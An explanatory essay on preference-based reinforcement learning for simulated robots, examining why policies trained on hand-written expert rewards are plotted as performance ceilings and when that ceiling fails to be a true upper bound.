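# Expert-designed rewards as the upper bound for robot policies trained on learned preferences

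## Hand-written rewards and rewards learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. A reward function scores its behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts that behaviour to raise later scores. Usually an engineer or a benchmark designer writes the reward function by hand. This is an expert reward, which papers often call the "ground-truth" reward. A learned reward is instead a neural network fitted to a teacher's judgments about which of two short clips of the robot is better. In experiments on learned rewards, researchers commonly train another robot directly on the expert reward and plot its score as an upper bound. To judge that comparison, readers need to know how people make each kind of reward and how much a typical experiment on learned rewards uses the expert reward.

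### One walking robot

*Walker2D*, from the Gymnasium software library of simulated tasks, is a good example for defining terms. The task is to make a two-dimensional, two-legged figure, with seven body parts joined by six hinges, move to the right without falling over.

At each time step the simulator outputs the *state*, here 17 numbers: the height and lean of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. The *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In this literature it is nearly always a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. After each action the reward function returns a single number, the *reward*. An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each, or eight seconds in total, but ends early if the walker falls.

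What the training algorithm tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with distant rewards counting for less. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, the paper behind a widely used preference-learning method, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to just under 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (0.8 seconds, for this walker) counts for about 37% of its face value. When researchers report how well a finished policy did, they usually drop the discount and add up the rewards of a whole episode.

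### What an engineer writes down

The walker's expert reward fits on one line:

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for each step on which the walker is still upright, $v$ is its forward speed in metres per second, and the last term is a penalty for effort. Gymnasium counts the walker as upright while its torso is between 0.8 and 2 metres off the ground and leans by no more than one radian, about 57 degrees. The effort penalty is only 0.006 with all six torques at full strength, so posture and speed determine almost all of the reward. Standing still earns 1 per step, walking at 1 m/s earns about 2, and running at 3 m/s about 4. Other engineers reduce the posture bonus gradually as the body tips over. In *Expanding Motor Skills through Relay Neural Networks* (2017), a similar walker gets $1/(1+|\theta|)$, where $\theta$ is the torso's angle.

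Much of the research on learned rewards uses a different walker, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and physical tasks in which the reward at each step nearly always lies between 0 and 1. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out its walking reward, which multiplies posture by speed:

$$r = \frac{3h + u}{4} \times \frac{5m + 1}{6}$$

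Here $h$ is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres high and falls towards 0 below that, $u$ runs from 1 for a vertical torso to 0 for an upside-down one, and $m$ is forward speed in metres per second, cut off below 0 and above 1. A walker standing still at full height earns 1/6 per step. At 0.5 m/s it earns about 0.58, and at 1 m/s it earns the maximum of 1, so going faster adds nothing. A walker sliding along the ground at 1 m/s with its torso flat would earn about 1/8, because $u$ is still one half. That is less than it would earn by standing still, but slightly more than Cao and colleagues suggest when they remark that a fallen walker earns nothing however fast it slides.

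The form of the formula matters, because two reasonable formulas for "walk forward without falling over" can rank the same two behaviours differently. Cao and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to write a reward for the same task without showing it the suite's reward. GPT-5 chose the same three quantities (speed, uprightness and height) but used a weighted sum, which gives a walker that simply stands at the right height half of the maximum. The speed term also peaks at 1 m/s and falls on both sides, so a walker moving at 2 m/s scores practically the same as one standing still, whereas the suite's reward gives the moving walker the maximum.

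All of these rewards are *dense*, meaning that nearly every step gives an informative number, so a slightly better gait immediately gets a slightly better score. A *sparse* reward is zero except when the task is done. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a suite of 50 simulated table-top tasks for a single Sawyer robot arm, and its window-opening task shows the difference clearly. The dense reward for this task runs up to 10 and combines how close the hand is to the handle with how close the handle is to its open position, so that the reward is high only when both distances are small. The arm therefore gets some reward for reaching toward the handle, long before the window moves. A sparse version would return 1 if the window is open and 0 otherwise.

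Adding intermediate rewards like these to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*. Yu and colleagues used it because they wanted the reinforcement-learning algorithms of the day to be able to learn every task. They also define each Meta-World task to include its reward function, along with a starting position for the object and a target position.

Sparse rewards are much easier to write, but as Lee and colleagues note in the PEBBLE paper, they often provide too little signal to train on. An untrained arm flails and almost never opens a window, so nearly every attempt scores zero and the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Dense rewards require more measurements, such as the position of the handle. A simulator provides these exactly, but a physical setup needs sensors, and Lee and colleagues cite accelerometers on doors and thermal cameras for pouring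 liquids. For this reason, *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) trains on Meta-World's success signal alone instead of its dense rewards, as the more realistic test.

That success signal also serves as a task metric, a measure of whether the policy completed the task, separate from the reward used in training. *Meta-World+* (2025), a standardised edition of the benchmark, scores a policy by its mean success rate, and the version that *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses supplies a yes-or-no success flag alongside the shaped reward. The Control Suite's walking tasks have no such flag, so the return under the expert reward is the only score available for them.

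### Learning a reward from comparisons

For some jobs nobody knows what formula to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the origin of the method in its modern form, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can still recognise the better of two attempts, and the method needs no more than that. It goes round in a loop:

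1. The robot acts for a while under its current policy, and the software records the states and actions.
2. The software cuts pairs of short clips out of the recording. A clip usually covers a second or two of behaviour, far less than an episode.
3. A teacher compares the two clips and picks the better one, or calls them equal. One such request is a preference query.
4. The software fits a neural network to all the answers so far. The network takes a state and an action and outputs one number, its predicted reward for that step.
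5. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the network's output.
6. The altered policy behaves differently, which supplies fresh clips, and the loop starts again.

In Meta-World, Cao and colleagues query the teacher 50 times every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 times over a training run of 500,000 steps. For the Control Suite's walker, they use 500 queries in all.

The repetition is necessary because a new policy moves at random, and a teacher can judge little about walking from clips of random movement. PEBBLE reduces this problem by having the robot explore before the first query, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Repetition also makes stored rewards out of date, because the reward changes every time the software refits the network. PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step after each refit so that the algorithm can keep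 learning from old data.

Step 4 needs a way to get from "this clip is better" to a number for each time step. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat{R}(A)$ for the sum of the network's predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. The model then gives the probability that the teacher prefers A to B as

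$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the network currently predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability $20.1 / 27.5 \approx 0.73$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of one player beating the other.

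The software then checks the prediction against the answer the teacher gave, using the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

with $y = 1$ if the teacher chose A, $y = 0$ for B and $y = 0.5$ for a tie. If the teacher chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the teacher chose B, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, a much larger penalty for a prediction that leaned the wrong way. Fitting means changing the weights so as to lower the average loss over all recorded queries. The size of the correction follows the size of the surprise: an answer of A pushes A's total up with a force of 0.27 and B's down by as much, whereas an answer of B pushes the two totals the other way with a force of 0.73.

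The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the network's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. A larger difference means a more confident prediction of the teacher's answer, and totals of 30 and 20 would put the probability above 0.9999.

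The comparisons also cover whole clips, while the policy trains on single steps. A fifty-step clip can have a total reward of 3 with 0.06 on every step, or with 3 on one step and 0 on the rest, and a single comparison cannot distinguish the two. The network has to infer each step's reward from many overlapping comparisons. With enough varied clips it often can, but the training data never includes the reward of any individual step.

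### The scripted teacher

The teacher is in principle a person, but in most published experiments it is a scripted teacher, a short program with a copy of the expert reward. Given two clips, the program adds up the expert reward over each and returns the clip with the higher total. Suppose the Control Suite's walker moves at half a metre per second for fifty steps in clip A, upright and at full height, and stands still for fifty steps in clip B. The totals are about 29 and 8, so the program answers A, and the network receives only that answer, not the totals.

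Papers use "oracle" to mean different things. Christiano and colleagues call such a program a synthetic oracle, while Cao and colleagues use "Oracle" in their plots for a policy trained directly on the expert reward.

The main reason for using a program is to save time and money. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At four seconds a query, a person would take about five and a half hours to answer the 5,000 queries of one Meta-World run. Cao and colleagues repeat each run with ten random seeds because results vary a good deal between seeds, so one method on one task would take some 55 hours, and they compare several methods on eight tasks. A program answers immediately and for free. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark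 for preference learning that also includes deliberately imperfect scripted teachers, call reliance on real human input "prohibitive" for evaluating candidate algorithms quickly.

Teachers answer fewer queries when they are people rather than scripts. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers answer 400 queries on the window-opening task, less than a tenth of what the scripted teacher answers in a standard run. The interface displayed each clip's cumulative reward above the animation as a "soft reference", so even the volunteers' answers were not wholly independent of a computed score.

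Besides being faster, a basic scripted teacher is more consistent than a person. The Bradley–Terry formula describes someone who chooses consistently when one clip is clearly better but less so when the two are close. The basic scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher score, even when the scores differ by a thousandth of a point and a person would see no difference.

A scripted teacher also makes the outcome easy to grade, because the function that answered the queries can score the finished policy. After training on human answers, researchers have no exact measure of how well the policy serves the person's wishes, since they can't observe the person's reward function, as Lee and colleagues point out in B-Pref. Researchers can also use the scripted teacher's function to train a policy directly, without queries or a learned reward network, and compare the two policies' scores.

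## Why the expert reward serves as the ceiling

The usual experiment with a scripted teacher uses one formula, the expert reward, in three ways. For the Control Suite's walker, it first determines which of two clips the teacher prefers, so all the task information in the learned reward comes from it. It also trains the reference policy, which receives the expert reward directly at every step, without queries. After training, the researchers run both this policy and the one trained on the learned reward, total the expert reward each earns, and use the reference policy's score as the ceiling.

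In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) say they measure return under the expert reward because it generated the teacher's preferences. Their learning curves show success rates instead, because their tasks come from Meta-World. Researchers working on robot arms commonly score policies with a task metric but still use the expert reward to answer queries and train the reference policy.

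### What the gap measures

The two policies share a simulator, a robot body and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the reward for each step comes from a different source. If the reference policy scores 950 and the other scores 760, the 190-point difference is the performance lost by learning the task from comparisons instead of from the reward itself.

That disadvantage could easily be large, because comparisons carry so little information. In the biggest walker experiment in the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues asked the teacher 140 queries every 20,000 steps, up to a total of 1,400, so the last answer came roughly 200,000 steps into training. By then, a reference policy has received an exact reward at every step, while the learned reward is based on 1,400 answers about pairs of clips.

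A scripted teacher also makes failures easier to diagnose. When a robot taught by people walks badly, the people may have answered carelessly, the reward network may have fitted their answers poorly, or the policy may have trained badly on a good reward. A scripted teacher rules out careless answers because it applies the expert reward exactly.

The gap between a policy's score and the expert-reward ceiling combines several causes in a single number. Lee and colleagues showed this on a four-legged robot with 1,400 queries. Recomputing the stored rewards each time the reward model was refit raised the score considerably, and letting the robot explore before the first query raised it further. The teacher and the number of queries stayed the same, so a shortfall from the ceiling is weak evidence that the teacher's answers contained too little information.

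The comparison is also less reliable if the two training runs differ in more than the reward. The PEBBLE paper describes the early exploration phase as part of PEBBLE and mentions no such phase for the reference policies. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used this phase for every policy, including those trained on the expert reward, to make the comparison fair.

### The argument behind the line on the chart

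Papers seldom spell out how they get from a curve near the ceiling to a claim about teaching robots. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The reference policy is the best that can be done under the expert reward.
2. The score measures how close another policy comes to the reference policy.
3. When a policy comes close, it does so because of the learned reward.
4. The expert reward states what people want.

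From these it follows that a method scoring near the ceiling captures what people want.

The scripted experiment has the more modest aim of measuring how much a method loses by learning from comparisons, and the first three premises are enough for that. Suppose the expert reward had the wrong sign on the walker's speed, so that it rewarded walking backwards. The scripted teacher would prefer clips of backward walking, the reference policy would walk backwards, and a good preference-learning method would produce a policy that also walked backwards and scored close to the ceiling. The experiment would still be a sound test of how well the method recovers a hidden reward from comparisons, even though neither policy would behave as anyone wanted.

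Premise 4 is needed to get from "the method recovered this formula" to "the method captured what people want". A scripted experiment cannot support this premise, because no person's wishes enter the experiment. PEBBLE reports that a walker trained on the expert reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

The first three premises are also open to question, even for the modest purpose. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee the best policy, so the reference policy may score below what the expert reward allows. The score is only a rough measure of closeness, since a walker that stands still gets a sixth of the maximum. Crediting the learned reward for a good score requires checking that the robot would not have scored well without it.

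The wider conclusion also depends on the teacher. Even if the expert reward matched people's wishes exactly, people would have to answer queries well enough for the method to recover it. Using a program that adds up fifty rewards without error as the teacher gives no evidence that they can, and B-Pref set out to fill this gap.

### PEBBLE against its reference policies

The PEBBLE paper (Lee et al.) calls the policies trained on the expert reward an upper bound "since we evaluate against the task reward function". Because the expert reward is used to score every policy, a policy trained on it directly should do at least as well as one trained on a reward inferred from preferences. This reasoning applies whether or not the expert reward is a good measure of the task.

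The PEBBLE paper trained two reference policies on the expert reward for each task, one with soft actor-critic (SAC) and one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO learns from fresh experience and then discards it. PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, so its natural comparison is SAC on the expert reward. The paper also rebuilt the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on top of PPO as a baseline, called it Preference PPO, and compared it with PPO on the expert reward.

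The locomotion tests used a simulated cheetah, walker and four-legged robot from the Control Suite. To give Preference PPO an advantage, the tests allowed it 1,400 or 2,100 queries, compared with 400, 700 or 1,400 for PEBBLE. Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched SAC's performance, but Preference PPO did not reach PPO's level with either number of queries.

Each method thus had its own ceiling, although both reference policies were trained on the same expert reward. If either policy had been the best possible under that reward, one line would have served for both methods. Each line instead shows how well a particular algorithm did with the expert reward, which is less than premise 1 requires. This is still the right comparison for measuring how much performance is lost by learning from queries instead of the expert reward, because it keeps the algorithm fixed.

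On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC's success rate and beat Preference PPO every time. The query budgets were far larger than for locomotion. They ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 queries for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and were 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At four seconds a query, a person would take about 56 hours to answer 50,000.

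The stated reason for the upper bound also fits these tasks less well. SAC trained on Meta-World's dense reward, but the chart shows the success rate. A policy that maximises the dense reward does not necessarily maximise the success rate, so the reference policy is a sensible comparison here but not a guaranteed maximum.

Lee and colleagues draw two conclusions from the benchmark results. The first is that PEBBLE can solve the tasks without observing the expert reward, which a scripted experiment can establish. The second, at the end of the Meta-World results, is that the work is "an important step towards anyone (non-experts included) being able to teach robots". That conclusion depends on premise 4 and on people answering thousands of queries roughly as well as the program did.

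PEBBLE also reports tests with human teachers, who were the researchers themselves and spent at most an hour each time. With 50 queries they taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip, and with 200 they taught the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. These results are impressive, and closer to the purpose of the method than any benchmark. But the benchmarks define no reward for a backflip or a wave, so there was no reference policy to serve as a ceiling. The experiments that could show how close a policy came to a ceiling used no human teachers.

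### B-Pref and the imperfect teacher

Later in 2021, three of the same researchers and a fourth, Anca Dragan, turned the comparison into a standard measure. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues divide one policy's score by the other's:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the learned-reward policy}}{\text{average return of the reference policy}}$$

Researchers use the expert reward to calculate returns for both the preference-trained policy and the reference policy, then divide the first by the second. A walker that earns 760 against the reference policy's 950 has a normalised return of 0.8. Normalising lets researchers compare results across tasks with different reward scales and methods built on different algorithms. For Meta-World tasks, B-Pref uses the success rate instead.

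B-Pref's other contribution was to make the scripted teacher fallible. Lee and colleagues considered a teacher with perfect answers unrealistic, and they wrote a program whose faults they could switch on one at a time. It starts from a weighted total of the expert reward over a clip of $H$ steps:

$$S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

and puts $\beta S(A)$ and $\beta S(B)$ into the Bradley–Terry formula, in place of the network's predicted totals, to get the probability of choosing each clip. The number $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is: at zero it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the higher total. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the early part of a clip counts. A third number, $\epsilon$, is the chance that the program reverses its answer after choosing. Two thresholds let it decline to choose.

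| Teacher | Setting that differs from Oracle | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$, thresholds at zero) | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Often picks the worse clip when the totals are close |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold above zero | Discards the query if both totals are low |
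| Equal | tie threshold above zero | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers, but Stoc errs mostly when the two clips have similar totals. When the totals differ by 0.1, it picks the better clip only 52% of the time. It is practically never wrong on the earlier pair, where the walker moves in one clip and stands still in the other. Mistake is wrong one time in ten on any pair, including that easy one.

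The Myopic teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last 20 steps of a fifty-step clip carry 88% of the weight. The Skip and Equal thresholds are each a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip, so they rise as the robot improves. For instance, a walker that averages 600 over a 1,000-step episode earns an average of 30 per fifty-step clip, so the Equal teacher calls two clips a tie if their totals differ by less than 3.

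Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with all six teachers on four tasks: the walker, the four-legged robot, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They ran each setting ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Scores fell most with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that can randomly prefer the clip with the lower total expert reward. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal.

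A modest share of wrong answers does so much harm partly because the loss function makes the largest corrections for the most surprising answers. If the network gives the better clip a 99% chance of being preferred, a correct answer pushes the two clips' total rewards apart with a force of 0.01, while a reversed answer pushes them together with a force of 0.99, so a single mistake cancels 99 correct answers. With one answer in ten reversed, the pushes balance where the network predicts 90%, which corresponds to totals about 2.2 apart. This gap is the same whether the clips differ hugely or slightly in quality, so the learned reward loses much of the information about how much better one behaviour is than another. Softening the labels during training, a common remedy for noisy data, brought only marginal gains when Lee and colleagues tried it on the walker.

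On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal produced higher scores than Oracle, even though Oracle never gives a wrong answer. This is probably because Oracle must choose between clips that are practically the same, which trains the network to treat a negligible difference as a real preference. How close a policy gets to the ceiling therefore depends on which kinds of answers the researchers allow as well as on the learning method.

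B-Pref also contains some direct evidence for premise 3, that the learned reward is responsible for a high score. Lee and colleagues ran policies trained by PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher and plotted the learned and expert rewards at each step. Apart from a difference in scale, the two curves were reasonably well aligned on the tasks tested. However, this evidence covers only the behaviour of finished policies. The curves don't show the rewards for the many things those policies no longer do, which also matter during training.

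The B-Pref results call for caution about the wider conclusion. With perfect answers, the methods approached the ceiling, but reversing ten per cent of the answers at random pulled their scores well below it. That error rate is not an extreme assumption about human teachers. The ceiling stayed the same because the reference policy is trained without the teacher's answers.

### Labels and claims in 2025 and 2026

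Recent papers still rely on expert rewards, but they differ in whether they plot the ceiling and in what they call it. The most traditional is *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes a way to choose queries and guide exploration. It tests the method on six Meta-World tasks, using a scripted teacher for speed. It describes SAC trained directly on the environment's reward as an "upper-performance limit". Cao and colleagues label the reference policy "Oracle" in their plots and call Meta-World's hand-written formulas the tasks' "true rewards".

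*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also reports policies trained with SAC on the expert reward, but describes them more cautiously as being "for reference". It still relies on them to define limited feedback, which it takes to mean fewer preference labels than a method would need to match SAC's performance. With budgets of 100 to 4,000 queries on six tasks, its method averaged 0.941 of SAC's score, compared with 0.698 for the best earlier method and 0.531 for PEBBLE. On the three Meta-World tasks the average was 1.000, although another table in the paper reports that the same method opened the window in only 65% of attempts.

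Papers whose policies reach the ceiling claim efficiency. PEBBLE used 1,400 queries to match SAC on the cheetah task, and Bai and colleagues report 96% of the best performance on that task with 100 queries. This progress is real and useful, whether or not the cheetah's reward describes running well.

In the same paper's second set of experiments, real people supplied the preferences instead of the expert reward, and the policies learned offline from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The reference policies were still trained on the expert reward, which was also used to score all policies on the locomotion and maze tasks. On four tasks where a simulated ant navigates a maze, the learned-reward policies averaged 58.67, and a reference policy trained with IQL, an offline algorithm, averaged 58.79. Bai and colleagues conclude that their method nearly matches IQL in the large mazes and sometimes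 surpasses it. Its leads there are about 2 and 4 points, with standard deviations of 10 and 16, so the results support the claim that it matches IQL better than the claim that it surpasses it.

This design tests more than a scripted experiment can, because a high score requires people's answers to lead to behaviour that also earns a high expert reward. A high score is some evidence for premise 4 on these tasks, but the evidence is modest because getting through a maze is a goal that leaves little room for a person's judgement to differ from a formula's result.

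Two papers from 2026 leave the expert-reward policy out of their main comparisons. In one of them, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) label most pairs of clips with a model that matches images to a written description of the task, and use a more reliable teacher for the uncertain pairs. They compare this method with PEBBLE given more queries, and report "oracle-level performance" on eight Meta-World tasks with 50 to 80% fewer queries to the teacher. The oracle is the teacher, which may be a person or a large vision-language model, so they are claiming that the method matches preference learning that gets all its answers from that teacher. A reader used to the plots of Cao and colleagues could easily take the phrase to mean that the robot performs as well as one trained on the expert reward, a stronger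 claim that Ghosh and colleagues do not test.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour cloning, in which a policy copies the actions in the recorded data, as its lower reference point. With 500 preferences, the paper's method raised the average success rate on ten Meta-World tasks from 57.3% to 78.3%. The main results include no policy trained on the expert reward, so they don't show how much of the remaining 21.7 percentage points such a policy would have gained.

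The expert reward still influences the preference labels in that experiment, but indirectly. Taranovic and colleagues trained a policy on that reward with SAC, saved copies during training, and used the best copy as the teacher. The teacher labels as preferred the clip whose actions it would have been more likely to take. A policy of this kind, which normally serves as the reference for comparison, therefore answers the queries here. Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people label 50 comparisons each on two tasks, and their method again outperformed the alternatives.

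*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) builds its main preference sets with the older method, in which a scripted teacher uses the environment's reward to label 2,000 pairs. It adds a setting with artificial label errors and, for manipulation tasks, one with human labels.

Half a dozen papers are too few to describe the whole field reliably, but they suggest that researchers still commonly use an expert reward, or a policy trained on one, to answer the queries. Plotting the expert reward's performance as a line on the chart has become optional. Papers that still include the line usually emphasize how few queries their method needed to reach it. Statements about people and real robots tend to come in the introduction or the closing paragraphs. Bai and colleagues, for example, end by describing their method as a step towards preference learning on real robots, and they list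 the fact that all their experiments took place in simulation as a limitation.

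## When the ceiling is a true upper bound

### The optimal policy and the reference policy

The *optimal policy* for a reward function has the highest expected return that any policy can achieve under it. If papers plotted that return as the ceiling, it would be a true upper bound.

What they plot is the score of the reference policy, which is whatever one algorithm found with one set of settings and one budget of training steps. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the expert reward $r$, and $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy. Then

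$$V_r(\pi_{\text{reference}}) \le V_r(\pi^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_r(\pi_{\text{learned}}) \le V_r(\pi^*)$$

The two inequalities give both policies the same true upper bound but don't rank them, so the learned-reward policy could perform better or worse than the reference policy.

Nobody knows the optimal policy for a walking robot, but the reward formula sometimes limits how much it can outscore the reference policy. The Control Suite's reward is at most 1 per step, so no policy can total more than 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode. Another policy can therefore beat a reference score of 950 by about 5% at most, but a reference score of 400 on a harder task leaves room for a score two and a half times as high. Gymnasium's walker has no such cap, because its reward keeps rising with speed.

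Even a perfect training run might not produce the highest possible score on the chart, because training discounts later rewards and the plotted score doesn't. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. One behaviour earns 0.5 at every step. Another earns nothing for the first 100 steps, while the robot gets into position, and then 1 at every step. The first has a discounted return of about 50 and the second about 37, so a policy that maximises discounted return chooses the first, even though it scores 500 on the chart and the second scores 900. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions during training, which the plotted score leaves out.

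### A reference policy that fails

The larger problem is that training may not find a good policy at all. Suppose a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with two options each time, and a wrong move ends the attempt. The expert reward is sparse: 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. A new policy moves at random, so it finishes once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts. The chance that it finishes at least once in 200 attempts is

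$$1 - \left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

In the other 82% of training runs, every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. It would need about 710 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding once.

If each correct move instead earns a reward of 0.1, a simple learner can repeat the moves that were rewarded and switch the one that ended the attempt. It can make at most ten wrong guesses, each of which ends one attempt, so it succeeds by the eleventh attempt at the latest and takes six attempts on average.

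The same policy is optimal under both rewards and earns 1 under each, but the reference policies are very different. Even if one success were enough for the algorithm to learn the whole sequence, the reference policy trained on the sparse reward with 200 attempts would average about 0.18 over many runs. A policy trained on a learned reward that finishes nine times in ten would have a normalised return of 5, or 500% of the "upper bound", while still falling short of the optimal policy.

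Whether a learned reward can give credit for partial progress depends on the teacher. A person can see that an attempt with seven correct moves is better than one with three, and the network can learn to reward partial progress from such answers. A scripted teacher that uses the sparse reward gives both attempts a total of zero and labels them a tie. In a purely scripted experiment, a sparse expert reward therefore limits both the reference policy and the policy trained on preferences. In several experiments, policies trained on learned rewards have beaten the reference policy, and the details of the teacher matter a great deal in those cases.

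### Rewards with the same optimal policy

The ten-move task is a special case of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone whatever the task. One is positive scaling: multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every return by 3, and the best policy stays the best. The other is potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

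$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance from the robot's hand to a window handle. The robot gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards from a starting state $s_0$:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

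Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The policy doesn't affect the start state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

In the ten-move task, let the potential be a tenth of the number of correct moves so far, with no discounting and a potential of zero once the attempt is over. The first nine correct moves earn 0.1 each, and the tenth earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. A wrong move after six correct ones earns $-0.6$, which cancels everything the attempt had earned. The learner gets a signal at every move, and only an attempt that completes the task ends with a total above zero.

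The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any potential left in the last state stays in the total and can change which policy is best. A constant added to every reward can also change the best policy if episodes can end early, though it is harmless if they all have the same length. For example, if 10 is subtracted from the reward of Gymnasium's walker at every step, standing earns −9 per step and running at 3 m/s earns about −6, so the walker does best by falling over at once to end the episode. The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, so this is a hazard in tasks where a fall ends the episode.

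Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a reward of 1 for every metre it moves towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. A robot that moves in circles then earns more reward on every lap. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the result, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles under a shaping reward that was not based on a potential. A potential-based reward would have subtracted in the second half of each lap what it added in the first.

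For a particular task, other changes to the reward are also harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all transformations that preserve the optimal policies in each task. A learned reward can therefore be quite different from the expert reward and still lead to the same behaviour.

Engineers don't generally stay within the safe set either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee. Even if training finds the optimal policy under such an expert reward, that policy may not be the best one for the job the engineer intended.

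### The same optimum, found or missed

Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy but can change how quickly training finds it, or whether training finds it within the budget. Müller and Kudenko demonstrate this on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent has to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. They used the optimal policy's expected return from each square as the potential, which is about as informative as a potential can be. Every optimal move then earns exactly zero, and every other move earns less.

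The learner in this experiment keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each move in each square. Müller and Kudenko varied only the starting value of these estimates. When they all started at −1 or all at 1, the learner failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to settle. Starting them at 0.01 also removed that delay.

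If the estimates start at 1, every untried move looks better than a correct move that has just earned zero, so the learner has to try everything, possibly several times. If they start at −1, even a poor move can look better than the untried ones, and the learner sticks with it. A starting value slightly above zero would seem to cause a much milder form of the first problem, but Müller and Kudenko describe it as the setting that let the learner tell optimal moves from unexplored ones.

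Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values produces the same updates as giving it the shaping reward. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a different starting point for learning, which can help or hurt.

A policy trained on a learned reward could score above the ceiling if that reward equaled the expert reward plus a helpful potential-based shaping term. The two rewards would have the same optimal policy, but the shaping term could help the learned-reward policy get closer to it than the reference policy does in the same number of training steps.

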